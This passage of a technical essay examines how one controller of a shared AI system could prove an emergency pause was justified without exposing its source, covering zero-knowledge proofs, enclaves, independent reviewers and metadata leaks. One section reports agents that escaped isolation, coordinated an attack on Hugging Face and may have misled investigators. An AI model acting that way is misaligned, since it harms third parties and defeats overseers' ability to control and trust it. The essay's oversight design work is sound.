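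| Membership | A commitment has the same content as one of many others | A's officers approved the pause, without showing which approval it was | 10.2 MB for 1,000 commitments | 338 milliseconds for 1,000 commitments |

Each proof is 287 bytes long. Making one on a 16-core computer took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, depending on the type of proof and the length of the text (up to 1,232 bytes). The prover also needs a key of up to several hundred megabytes. Frankle and colleagues consider this acceptable because approving surveillance often takes hours or days anyway. A has less time, so it should pause the system with only the commitment and file the proof within, say, an hour. If no valid proof arrives, the servers can end the pause.

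The agency needs the random value in the judge's commitment to prove that its request matches the order, so the judge includes that value in the sealed order. A would have to pass on random values in the same way if its officers and security team sealed separate documents. The fixed size of a circuit reveals the length of the text unless A pads every reason to the same length.

The comparison with courts has a weakness, because A has no judge. The agency proves that it stayed within a court's order, while A's officers approve A's own action. Their signatures can show that A followed its internal procedure, but two officers who want to stop B's experiment can just as easily sign an invented reason.

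In *SAMPL* (2019), Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues object that the proofs of Frankle and colleagues show knowledge of an order but not compliance with it. This is too harsh on the equality proof, which connects the request to the order, but the proofs cannot show what the company actually sent. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that an agency and a company working together could post consistent false records, or nothing at all.

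*SAMPL* adds an Enforcer, an independent body that every request and delivery must pass through. Without reading the user's messages, it checks that both stay within the order. Panwar and colleagues suggest that a government watchdog could do this, such as the inspector general who already audits the FBI after the event.

In A's case, the servers that hold the weights could act as the Enforcer. They already receive the pause command, so they can compare it with the action in *x* and refuse it if the two differ. Without that check, A could prove that a 72-hour pause was justified and then send a command to erase the weights. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández call this separation between the approved request and the executed action a central open problem for AI agents.

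### What a proof costs in 2026

Simple proofs are now fast enough to run while an AI agent waits. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a gateway that lets one agent prove a fact to another without sending the data. In the main example, a trading agent proves that a client's $7.35 million order is below a $10 million limit without revealing the amount. Gopalakrishna reports that, on a single virtual processor core, the proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check, and is 608 bytes long. The detailed measurements give these figures for one 32-bit range proof, and a limit needs two, so the whole process probably takes about twice as long.

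Eleven experiments tested the gateway against attacks. It rejected altered proofs, proofs reused for a different request, and 2,000 randomised forgeries. In a separate run over a live connection, the gateway also rejected a valid proof that the agent had attached to the wrong order.

Several other projects apply such proofs to AI agents, though the strength of their evidence varies. According to Gopalakrishna, Aegis was the first proposed system for proving that an agent's private data comply with a policy, but its published proving times come from a simulation. *NiyamAI* lets an agent use a tool only after a proof that a separate judge model ran correctly. Outside AI, *zk-Agreements* (2025) uses proofs to show that a contract's visible outcome complies with its confidential terms. A's problem is similar, except that A's rule is public and its facts are secret.

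None of these measurements covers the whole override relation, which is much larger than a single limit. SHA-256 processes text in blocks of 64 bytes, and each block adds more than 20,000 equations to a typical circuit. A reason of 1,232 bytes takes about 20 blocks, or at least 400,000 equations, and the circuit must also check three signatures. Hash functions designed for circuits, such as Poseidon, need only a few hundred equations for a short input, but cryptographers have studied them for much less time than SHA-256. Because there are only a few overrides a year, A can use SHA-256 and accept the slower proof.

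### Setup keys and mistakes in the circuit

Many SNARKs need a trusted setup, in which someone uses secret random numbers to generate the proving and verification keys. Anyone who keeps those numbers can later forge proofs of false statements that pass verification. If A ran the setup alone, B and C could not rely on its proofs.

The three controllers can run the setup together. In simplified form, the keys contain *g* raised to the powers *t*, *t*² and so on, and nobody can be allowed to know *t*. A starts with a secret number, B raises the results to powers of a second secret number, and C does the same with a third. *t* is the product of all three numbers. B doesn't have to trust A or C, because the keys are safe as long as B destroys its number. Frankle and colleagues propose a joint setup among courts and other public institutions, but rival controllers may be even better suited to it,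 since each has a reason not to help the others cheat.

The choice of proof system determines how often they must do this:

| Proof system | Setup | Size of a proof | If elliptic curves turn out to be weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | A new one for every version of the rule | 128 to 256 bytes | A could prove false statements |
| PLONK | One for all rules up to a chosen size | Under 1 KB | A could prove false statements |
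| Bulletproofs | None | 608 bytes for one 32-bit range proof | A could prove false statements |
| Hash-based proofs | None | Tens to hundreds of kilobytes | The proofs stay sound |

The last column matters because of the flaws that AI companies reported in December 2026. Gopalakrishna's Bulletproofs use a group built on the same curve as Ed25519, which Valsorda suspects is broken or badly weakened. *zk-Agreements* uses PLONK on BN254, a pairing curve of similar size. It puts that curve's security at 128 bits, although many cryptographers have rated it nearer 100 since attacks improved in 2016. As with a Pedersen commitment, the reason stays hidden if such curves fail, but B and C could no longer trust a new proof. Hash-based proofs are safer, and their size of a few hundred kilobytes per entry hardly matters in an override log. The officers and sources also need signatures that do not depend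 on elliptic curves. Otherwise, A could forge the signatures and truthfully prove that they verify.

A sound proof system does not help if the circuit contains the wrong rule. If the programmer forgets to check that the two officers are different people, one officer's signature could be counted twice. Every honest proof would still verify, so B and C might not notice the mistake until A exploited it.

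Mistakes also occur in the procedure around the proofs. Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, used software to check whether several protocols always identify the party that broke the rules. One was Accountable Algorithms, Kroll's protocol for proving that an authority computed its decisions correctly. It needed two fixes before the software could verify it. Each case study required between 7 and 31 checks, and most took tenths of a second.

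The controllers could apply such tools to their override procedure and, before anyone relies on it, have B and C each try to prove reasons they know are false. All three should then sign the circuit. In Gopalakrishna's gateway, only a governance team can sign a rule, because otherwise a compromised agent could register a limit so high that everything passes.

### Checking the reason inside a hardware enclave

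A hardware enclave can check the rule without any circuits. It is a protected part of a processor that runs a program while hiding its memory from the rest of the computer. The processor signs an attestation, a statement containing the program's hash and result. A would load the reason and evidence into the enclave, which would run an ordinary program for the override rule and output "complies". B and C would check the processor's signature and compare the program's hash with the one they had approved.

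This takes much less computing power than proving the same computation in zero knowledge, and programmers can write and test the rule in an ordinary language. But B and C have to trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine.

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that rely on physical access to the computer: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three insert a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The Battering RAM board cost about $50. WireTap and TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. TEE.fail worked on newer DDR5 memory and also affected AMD processors. Intel and AMD say they do not promise protection against physical attacks.

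If A keeps the machine, A could extract the key and sign "complies" for any text, and if B keeps it, B might read the reason. A neutral data centre is better, although using one creates an incentive to bribe its staff. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to choose who keeps the machine, because A computes the proof on its own computer and the secret never leaves that computer.

An enclave can still strengthen a proof by showing which program read the data. Gopalakrishna proposes linking the enclave's attestation and the proof to each other. The attestation contains a hash of the commitment and the request, and the proof's challenge includes a hash of the attestation, so nobody can replace one without invalidating the other. The rules also name the program that may make the proof. For A, the approved program could fetch records directly from an access server, so A's staff could not edit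 them on the way.

So far Gopalakrishna has tested this design only with a mock attestation authority, whose secret anybody can derive. The tests show that the steps fit together, but they do not show whether the design is secure against someone who controls the hardware. An enclave may also have no network connection of its own, so the program has to set up an encrypted connection to the access server from inside the enclave. Otherwise the surrounding computer could give it false records.

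### A valid proof of a false reason

A proof, like a commitment, covers only what A wrote. If the rule does not require a signature from an enrolled source, A can invent a source, have two officers sign the reason and still produce a valid proof. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limit than the computation that proving requires. Bamberger and colleagues likewise say that in a lawsuit, a proof run on false data is meaningless. They suggest connecting the data to the facts by other means, such as outside auditors, contracts, or court orders backed by penalties for contempt.

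*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that this problem also has a mathematical side. It studies claims whose truth depends on an oracle, an outside source of answers such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test. A would have to prove such a claim if the rule required an independent expert to find that the access records show copying. B could ask the expert only by sending the records that A wants to hide.

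No general method can verify every claim that a secret meets an agreed rule and also keep the secret. The proof uses a huge table of random bits, with one row for every possible secret. A tells B that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is that row's label. Anyone can look up an entry, but only by naming the row. A cheat could pick a row, pretend that it contains only zeros and otherwise behave exactly like an honest prover. B can expose the pretence only by looking up that row, which requires knowing its label. Any procedure that protects B from this cheat therefore gives B the secret when the claim is true.

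The result holds even if B can spend far longer checking than the original computation took. It also extends to debate, in which a second AI system argues against the first in front of a judge. But it rules out only a method that works for every possible claim, so particular claims may still have private proofs.

Signatures offer a way around the result. If the expert signs each question together with the answer, A can prove that it holds a question about its records and a signed "yes", without showing either. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every computation that consults an oracle, assuming only a collision-resistant hash function. However, the expert sees the records, and B and C have to trust the expert to sign only genuine answers. This is better than trusting A if A cannot control the expert.

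### Sources and sensors that sign their reports

Signed evidence makes it harder for A to lie, but how much harder depends on who holds the signing keys. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent may take a risky action only after several independent services have signed that the conditions for it are met. To deploy new software, for example, the agent needs signed results from the testing, code-review and security services. Each signature applies to one request and expires after a set time. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the check still depends on signers being honest and keeping their keys safe.

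For A, the most useful signer is probably the server that holds the weights. It can sign a record of every large read. A can then prove that it has a record showing that an account at B read more than 5% of the weights in the hour before the pause, without revealing the account name or the exact amount. This evidence doesn't depend on an informant's honesty. But the employee may have been making an authorised backup, and if B administers the server, B could switch the records off. No single controller should therefore hold the server's signing key.

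A human source is harder to enrol. If A could add keys to the list by itself, it could add one for a person who does not exist. If B had to approve each key, it would learn who informs on it. An independent registrar could meet each source and add the key without telling B or C whose it is. The proof would then show that the report was signed with a real person's key. That person could still be mistaken, lying or under pressure, or could have given A the key.

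Enrolment also puts the source at risk, because a signing key on a phone is evidence against its owner. Many informants would refuse to carry one, and someone who notices the copying by chance will not have enrolled beforehand. If the rule accepted only enrolled sources, A could not use the override based on reports from people who had not enrolled.

Requiring two sources involves a similar tradeoff. If each source's report is wrong 10% of the time and errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. But if a second source could notice the copying in only one case out of five, A could not prove four out of five real thefts.

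The rule can reduce this problem by tying the length of the pause to the evidence. A might pause the system for six hours on its word alone, for 24 hours with proof that an enrolled source signed the report, and for 72 hours if a server record supports it. Six hours may be enough to change passwords and stop the copying. A would then gain much less time by inventing a reason, and an informant who never enrolled could still trigger a short pause.

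### Rules that a circuit can and cannot check

Override rules tend to use words such as "imminent" and "proportionate", which a zero-knowledge proof cannot test directly. Bamberger and colleagues explain that a proof needs unambiguous data and a precise claim that the parties agree on beforehand. Their example is a lawsuit over a stolen customer list. If the lists contain only names, a program can count the matches. If they also contain notes about each customer, an expert must first define, without seeing either list, when two notes are similar enough to count as a match. The parties then apply that definition in zero knowledge.

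The controllers could likewise define "imminent" as a signed report, less than 24 hours old, that copying has begun. It is easy to prove that this definition has been met, but the definition excludes a credible report that an employee will copy the weights tomorrow. A would also know exactly what a false report has to contain. Salfeld-Nebgen notes that such a system can enforce a stated rule faithfully without ensuring that the rule is right.

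Precise limits also help thieves, because an employee who knows that reading 5% of the weights in an hour counts as an emergency can read 4% and wait. The controllers might therefore want to keep the limit secret. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park (2017) show how to prove compliance with a rule that the public cannot read. They write about secret law in the United States, where the government can hide both a record and the rule that governs it for national security reasons. Their design lets the public verify that secret records obey secret rules, and it prevents anyone from backdating a record. They also describe a variant that charges an agency a fee when it breaks a rule, without revealing the record.

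For the override log, a neutral committee could choose the limit and publish a commitment to it. A would prove that the server's record exceeds the limit, and B and C would know that nobody had changed the limit to suit the case. The commitment alone would not show that the limit is sensible, since a limit of zero would make every record an emergency, so the committee could add a proof that it lies between 1% and 10%. A simple range proof could not rule out all the possible loopholes in a longer secret rule, so someone B and C trust would have to read it.

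"Proportionate" is harder to replace with numbers, because it requires comparing the harm of the pause with the harm it prevents. The controllers could give the question to an agreed AI model and have A prove that the model answered "yes". Gopalakrishna considers this too slow for AI agents, since the best proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters take about 15 minutes. That would be acceptable for a few overrides a year. More seriously, A could rewrite its reason in private until the model answered "yes", and the proof would cover only the successful version. The proof also wouldn't show that the answer was right. If B and C want a judgement they can question, they need a person who is allowed to read the reason.

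## Independent reviewers who read the sealed reason

A reviewer can judge whether a pause was proportionate, question A, and ask for more evidence when an answer seems inadequate. The drawbacks are that someone outside A may learn who the source is, and that B and C have to accept a verdict based on evidence they cannot see.

### From the opening to a signed verdict

If the controllers have chosen a reviewer beforehand, the review of the pause at 02:14 could take five steps:

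1. A gives the reviewer the opening (*r* and *m*) and the evidence files on a computer without a network connection.
2. The reviewer computes *H*(*r*, *m*), compares the result with *c*, and checks the evidence files against the hashes in *m*.
3. The reviewer questions the officer who received the source's report.
4. The reviewer compares the report with records that A does not control, such as the access records of the servers that hold the weights.
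5. The reviewer signs a verdict and adds it to the override log.

In step 2, the reviewer should take *c* from a copy of the log that B and C have signed. If A supplied the copy, it could replace *c* with a commitment to a more favorable reason.

The verdict contains the log entry number, the override rule version, the date, *c* and one of several agreed results, but nothing from the reason. The reviewer signs all of these together, so A cannot attach an approval to a different override. B and C check the signature and learn that the reviewer read the text A sealed that night. On day 180, they can compare the verdict with whatever A opens, which gives the reviewer a reason to be careful.

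A reviewer's request for records can reveal the secret to B. If the reviewer asks for one employee's access records, B learns whom A suspects. Asking for the records of all 200 staff hides the name, but if the reviewer does this only after an accusation of theft, B can still infer the category of the reason. B should therefore send the access records of all 200 staff every week, whether or not anyone has used an override.

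### How the wording of a verdict can leak

An honest reviewer could expose the source by explaining a verdict. Suppose the reviewer writes that the source "sees the access records every day and has been reliable before". If six of B's employees see those records every day, B can limit its investigation to those six people.

A fixed list of verdicts prevents such slips. The reviewer might have four: the reason meets the rule, it does not, the evidence is insufficient to decide, or the opening does not match the commitment. A choice among four conveys at most 2 bits of information, while singling out one of 200 employees takes about 7.6 bits.

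The reviewer has to use the same wording every time. British intelligence agencies follow a similar policy when they "neither confirm nor deny" that somebody is an informant. Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain (2025), in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*, quote a 2003 judgment that explains why. If the government denies that one person is an agent but refuses to comment on the next, people will suspect that the second person is an agent. Likewise, if the reviewer once added that no human source was involved, B would suspect a source whenever the reviewer left that sentence out.

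Four verdicts give B and C little information about how strong the evidence was. The reviewer could instead grade several questions separately. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, does this in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). For each of Anthropic's claims, METR rates the evidence and the reasoning as sufficient or as having significant or critical issues, then says how far it agrees with the claim. Three questions with three grades each give 27 combinations, or about 4.8 bits. That is still too little to identify an employee, but an unusual combination could help B narrow the list.

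The fixed list prevents only accidental disclosure. A reviewer who wants to tell B the source's name can do so by phone, so the choice of reviewer matters more than the wording.

### Who B could trust with the reason

The reviewer reads A's secret and, while testing it, many of B's internal records. B therefore needs a reviewer who has a reason to read those records other than using them against B.

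An insurer that would have to pay for stolen weights wants to know whether the theft is real, but it would also like to find that B was careless, because it could then raise the premium or refuse to pay. A security company has the right skills but may hope for a contract from A next year. A retired judge from a country outside the arrangement has long experience of weighing testimony and little use for B's secrets, but would need a technical assistant, who would also read the reason. The judge and assistant are probably the easiest reviewers for B to accept, provided that the controllers pay them equally and in advance.

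If each controller had a seat on the panel, B's member would read the name of an informant on B's own staff. A's member would usually support the pause and B's would oppose it, leaving C's to decide. The decision would then rest on the judgement of one reviewer, though any of the three could leak the reason. Members who represent a controller could safely read only the fields that do not identify the source.

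A better arrangement lets each controller veto reviewers but not appoint them. An outside body, such as an arbitration institute, proposes twelve candidates. Each controller may strike out only three, so B cannot reject everybody and at least three remain. After an override, a public random number selects the reviewer from them. The controllers should use their vetoes before any override, so that B cannot strike out whoever seems most likely to believe a particular accusation. However, A will strike out sceptics and B will strike out people who tend to trust intelligence reports, so the remaining candidates may be those with the least relevant experience.

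The US court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance also doesn't let the applicant choose the judge. According to the U.S. Code's *Designation of judges*, the Chief Justice publicly designates eleven judges from at least seven US judicial circuits. If one of them denies an application, the government cannot take it to another.

More reviewers may catch more mistakes, but each one is another person who could leak. Suppose each has a 5% chance of leaking the reason, approves an invented reason 20% of the time and rejects a genuine one 10% of the time, independently of the others:

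| Who reads the reason | Leak | Approval of an invented reason | Rejection of a genuine reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Two, who must both approve | 9.8% | 4% | 19% |
| Three, by majority | 14.3% | 10.4% | 2.8% |

One reviewer seems enough for a short pause, because a leak could get the source killed, while B and C lose a few days of work if the approval is wrong. An override that erases the weights may justify three reviewers.

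### Judges who review emergencies afterwards

British and American law both let officials start surveillance in an emergency and require a judge to review it soon afterwards. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 24*, an official who issues an urgent interception warrant must inform a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge. The commissioner must approve or refuse the warrant by the end of the third working day after it was issued, and a refusal ends it. *Part 5 Equipment interference* sets the same limit for hacking into phones and computers. During the pandemic in 2020, the government temporarily extended these limits to nine working days.

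The American rule comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, the Attorney General must inform a judge when authorising emergency surveillance and apply for an order within seven days. Without an order, the surveillance must stop when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge denies the application or when the seven days end, whichever comes first.

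Both limits are too slow for A's pause. If A stopped the system early on a Friday, the 72 hours would end on Monday, but a British commissioner would have until Wednesday and an American applicant until the following Friday. The controllers could ask the reviewer for a first verdict within 24 hours on whether the opening matches and a genuine report seems to exist, then a full verdict within two weeks. They should copy the American rule of immediate notice so that the reviewer can start while memories and records are fresh.

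#### What a low refusal rate means

Judicial Commissioners rarely refuse a warrant. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024*, from the office that oversees British surveillance (IPCO), says they considered 3,059 interception warrants that year and refused one. They also considered 3,036 warrants for hacking into specific equipment and refused eight. Of the warrants that went ahead, 264 for interception and 565 for hacking were urgent. The figures do not show whether any of the refused warrants were urgent.

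IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* attributes the low number of refusals to careful applications and rigorous judges, but judges who deferred to the agencies would produce the same number. The number of refusals also understates how often reviewers intervene. In 2024 commissioners asked for clarification in 93 cases, most of which were approved after the applicant supplied more information or revised the application. IPCO also made 320,539 decisions on requests for communications data, such as who telephoned whom. It returned 29,129 of these requests for more work and rejected 65.

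The controllers could measure deference directly by giving each reviewer ten invented files a year, some with a planted flaw such as an altered access record, and publishing how many flaws the reviewer found. With only a few real overrides a year, they would learn much more from these drills than from the refusal rate.

#### Checking the file behind the application

A judge who reads carefully can still approve a false statement. Under the U.S. Code, the surveillance court decides probable cause on the facts the government submits, and the target is not there to dispute them.

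The US Justice Department's inspector general checked how accurate those facts were after a 2019 review found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. FBI agents must keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application. In March 2020 the inspector general reported on a sample of 29 applications. The FBI could not find the original files for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported facts, about 20 per application on average.

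In the full audit of September 2021, the inspector general counted more than 400 failures to follow the procedure in the same 29 applications. By then the FBI and the Justice Department had reported 209 errors to the court and judged four of them material. The inspector general also found that at least 183 other applications, out of more than 7,000, had missing or incomplete files.

The department itself considered most of the errors minor, but the judges had little chance to find any of them because the FBI kept the files. In 2024 Congress ordered the Attorney General to issue procedures for reviewing case files to make sure that applications about US citizens and residents are accurate and complete.

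A's reason is short enough that a reviewer can ask for the document behind every sentence. These documents would expose an unsupported claim, but to find a report that A left out, the reviewer needs to search A's own files on the source.

### When the reviewer hears only one side

B may have a simple explanation that A's evidence does not mention, such as an authorised backup. British courts face the same problem when one party is not allowed to see the evidence against it. A government law officer then appoints special advocates, lawyers who read the secret material and challenge it on that party's behalf. The advocates can meet the party before they read this material, but afterwards they can discuss it with the party only through a request that security officials have cleared. Carr and colleagues write that the advocates reduce the unfairness of such hearings but do not remove it.

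Their own case shows how much harm the restriction can do. In 2022 the British government went to court to stop the BBC from identifying X, an informant for MI5, the domestic security service. The BBC planned to report that X had abused two partners. A senior MI5 officer testified that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied X's role to the journalist Daniel De Simone, but its head of communications had told De Simone that X was an informant in a series of conversations in June 2020.

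The BBC's special advocates asked for notes of the conversations. When MI5 replied that there were none, they sent eleven more questions, including whether the officer who testified had taken part. The answers contained at least two apparently false statements. De Simone had notes and a recording that could have exposed the falsehood, but did not know about the questions. The court learned the truth only after De Simone produced this evidence in late 2024.

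B could reduce this risk by giving its advocate the backup schedules, staff permissions and known faults in the access records before the advocate reads anything. B would have to guess what is relevant, because it does not know the accusation. The weekly set of records would help for the same reason.

The public judgments in X's case avoided revealing whether X was an informant, which protected the secret but also the false testimony. The government refused to confirm X's role until shortly before a hearing in June 2025, long after MI5 had admitted its mistake. This refusal cast formal doubt on De Simone's truthful account. Reviewers therefore need a way to correct a verdict publicly, using the same fixed wording.

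#### One false account, several reviewers

MI5 misled its overseers as well as the court. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) explains that MI5 relied on its earlier wrong answers to the advocates and the court when it assured IPCO that it had never confirmed Agent X's role. X's file contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry. According to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, an early draft of an IPCO report contradicted MI5's false testimony, but IPCO rewrote it after MI5 supplied false information.

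The table above is based on the assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently. In this case the advocates, the court and IPCO all relied on one man's account of his telephone calls, so another reviewer hearing the same account would have added little. The controllers gain more from a second source of evidence than from another reviewer.

IPCO's rewritten draft also suggests a safeguard. The reviewer could put a commitment to the draft verdict in the log before showing A the draft. If A's objections changed the verdict, a later reviewer could open the draft and ask what evidence A had offered.

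Carr and colleagues also say that evidence should come from the person who knows the facts directly, and that an official who speaks for an agency should name the people who supplied the information. A's reviewer could adopt this guidance. MI5 had treated the lack of a written record as proof that nobody had confirmed X's role, although its own policy required staff to write up all contacts with the media. The judges said the missing record should have made MI5 less confident.

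A also should not choose which summary the reviewer reads. After the false testimony came to light, the government gave the court an edited version of an outside lawyer's review of what had gone wrong. BBC's *How MI5 piled falsehood on falsehood in the case of neo-Nazi spy* reports that the lawyer and a senior MI5 official both vouched for the edited version. The special advocates got the full version only after the judge indicated they should have it. The court later found that the procedural defects in MI5's investigations were so serious that it could not rely on their conclusions.

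Even full cooperation can be slow. IPCO's *Agent X Progress update* notes that relevant material was still emerging more than three years after inspectors first looked at the case. The British government promised closer oversight of MI5 on the day the final report appeared, according to *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (Lawless, 2026).

### Outside reviewers at AI companies

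AI companies have begun letting outsiders read documents that the public sees only in part. In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety.

METR checked the scope of the redactions, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any hidden passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It accepted all five redactions, though it found that one of the passages marked as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. It also thought Anthropic could publish part of another passage with little downside. A reviewer could make the same four checks on the fields that A wants to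 keep closed after day 180.

The reviewers also asked more than two dozen questions. Some answers resolved their concerns, and the review marks where private information changed a rating. In some places it summarises what Anthropic disclosed, and in others it mentions only that the company explained the point. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) also interviewed key employees.

Some problems were visible in public documents. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees surveyed believed that, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after a follow-up. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting arguments weak.

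Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review, and because the process was still a trial, it could also block publication. It did not block publication, and the only redaction was one minor point that METR reworded to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. METR published its reviews of both the first draft and the revised report, with a list of the differences. METR (2026) did the same in May for a section of another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI that automates research.

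#### Six days at OpenAI

A later investigation resembles A's case more closely, because its reviewers had to establish what happened. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

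OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not question the main model involved. Both sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was outside the scope.

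OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR objected that these were incomplete, the company supplied a much larger set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. A's reviewer could run the same test by picking 100 file accesses at random from the servers and looking for each in the records that A or B had supplied.

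The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The same model had also supplied about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that it misled the investigators. If A's reviewer uses AI to search a large volume of records, that AI should be neither the shared system nor a model that A or B controls.

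OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The published report begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The statement is useful because readers learn whether the redacted parts matter without seeing them.

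METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of its decisions during drafting. A reviewer who depends on A's goodwill would feel the same pressure. The override rule should therefore guarantee access to people, files and servers in advance, so that A cannot negotiate the terms after using its power.

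#### California's rule on redactions

California has put part of this into law. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety documents. They may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

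For an override log, A could likewise publish one line for each closed field, such as "identity of a person at risk". The Californian clause does not require anyone outside the company to read the hidden text, or a commitment that would expose later changes to the stored copy. A reviewer and A's commitment would fill these gaps. Five years of storage may also be too short, since a dispute could arise later. The U.S. Code requires the government to keep its surveillance applications and orders for at least ten years.

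### Guarding against capture, deference and leaks

A reviewer who works with A for years may come to see emergencies the way A's officers do. Single terms of three years, with no reappointment and no later job with any of the controllers, would make this less likely. But a new reviewer doesn't know the earlier cases. In 2024 Congress required that, where practicable, the judge who approved surveillance of a US citizen or resident also decide whether to extend it. That judge is more likely to notice when the government's account changes. The controllers could keep this knowledge and still limit each reviewer's familiarity with A by sending a second override about the same employee to the original reviewer and every new matter to somebody else.

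Random second reviews make it harder for a captured or overly trusting reviewer to protect A for long. After each verdict, the case could have a one-in-four chance, decided by a public random number, of going to another reviewer, who reads the same opening without seeing the first verdict. If A invented three reasons and the first reviewer approved them all, there would be about a 58% chance that at least one went to a second reviewer. Assuming, as before, a 5% leak risk per reader, the second reviews raise the average risk from 5% to only 6.2%.

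Giving the reviewer direct access to evidence addresses the weakness that the FBI audits and X's case exposed. The reviewer could have a read-only account on the servers that hold the weights and could visit A's offices to search the source's file. B may object that such an account lets an outsider study its staff, so the account should cover only the access records, not the weights or B's experiments. The servers should log each search in a file that only the reviewers can read, because the log would otherwise show B where the reviewer was looking.

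Leaks are the hardest problem to police. A cannot trace them by giving each reader a slightly different copy of the sealed text, as organisations sometimes do with secret documents, because only one version matches the commitment. The reviewer can still read the text in a guarded room without a phone, and the log can list everyone who has read it. If B learns the source's name, that list shows which reviewers knew it, but the list alone cannot prove who talked because A's own officers knew it too.

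## What a sealed entry still reveals

Even if every reviewer keeps quiet, B can learn a good deal from the entry's metadata, which is everything it shows besides the reason, such as its time, author, length and category. Encrypting the reason does not hide these details. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) gives the example of a journalist in contact with someone in a government department. An observer who learns of the contact may expose the source without reading their messages.

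### What the time of the pause gives away

Suppose B's records show that an employee started a large transfer at 01:54, and A pauses the system 20 minutes later. If B makes one large transfer a day, a pause at a random time has only a 1.4% chance of coming within 20 minutes after it. B will therefore assume that the transfer prompted the pause, and ask who could have told A. Of B's 200 staff, perhaps nine were logged in at that hour, and four of those had opened the page that lists current transfers. One of the four started the transfer, so B has three suspects without having broken the commitment.

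B could also be wrong. If the source reported an earlier, smaller copy, B might punish somebody who never spoke to A. Outside observers made a similar mistake in 2018 with a sealed American court case. The appeals court's list of filings had 39 entries, and the public could read two of them, according to the National Constitution Center's *Is Supreme Court weighing Mueller's powers*. Lawfare reports that a journalist overheard a man asking for the latest sealed filing from Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. Three hours later, a sealed response appeared in a grand jury case. The former prosecutor Nelson Cunningham took the case's unusual speed as a hint that Mueller had subpoenaed President Trump. According to Law&Crime, he found it "even more telling" that the only judge Trump had appointed to that court had withdrawn from the case.

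The case did concern Mueller's investigation, but the witness was a company owned by a foreign country (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Reporters Committee secures partial unsealing win in mystery Mueller grand jury subpoena*). B's guesses would probably be better, because B can compare the log with its own staff and access records.

A log cannot hide the time of a pause from people whose programs stop working, but it can hide several other details:

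| Detail | Can the log hide it from B? |
|---|---|
| When the system stopped, and for how long | No, B's own programs stop |
| Who ordered the pause | In principle, but B and C need to know who used the power |
| Length of the reason | Yes |
| Category of emergency | Yes, until A opens that field |
| Which reviewer read the reason | Yes |
| Which earlier override concerned the same suspect | Only partly, because there are few overrides |

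A could wait until the morning, when 120 people are logged in, but the copying would continue for hours. The controllers could also hold drills, pausing the system at random times so that a real pause stands out less. But 24 drills a year would fall into at most 24 of the year's 26,280 twenty-minute periods, so a pause straight after a suspicious transfer would still look real.

The source is safer if A could have learned of the copying in another way. Suppose the servers automatically send all three controllers a report of the time and size of every large read. B then can't conclude from the timing that A has an informant, since A may have acted on the report. B might object to A watching its work this closely, even though the reports don't need to include names. The reports don't protect the source if the employee copies the weights in pieces too small to trigger one.

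### Hiding the other details

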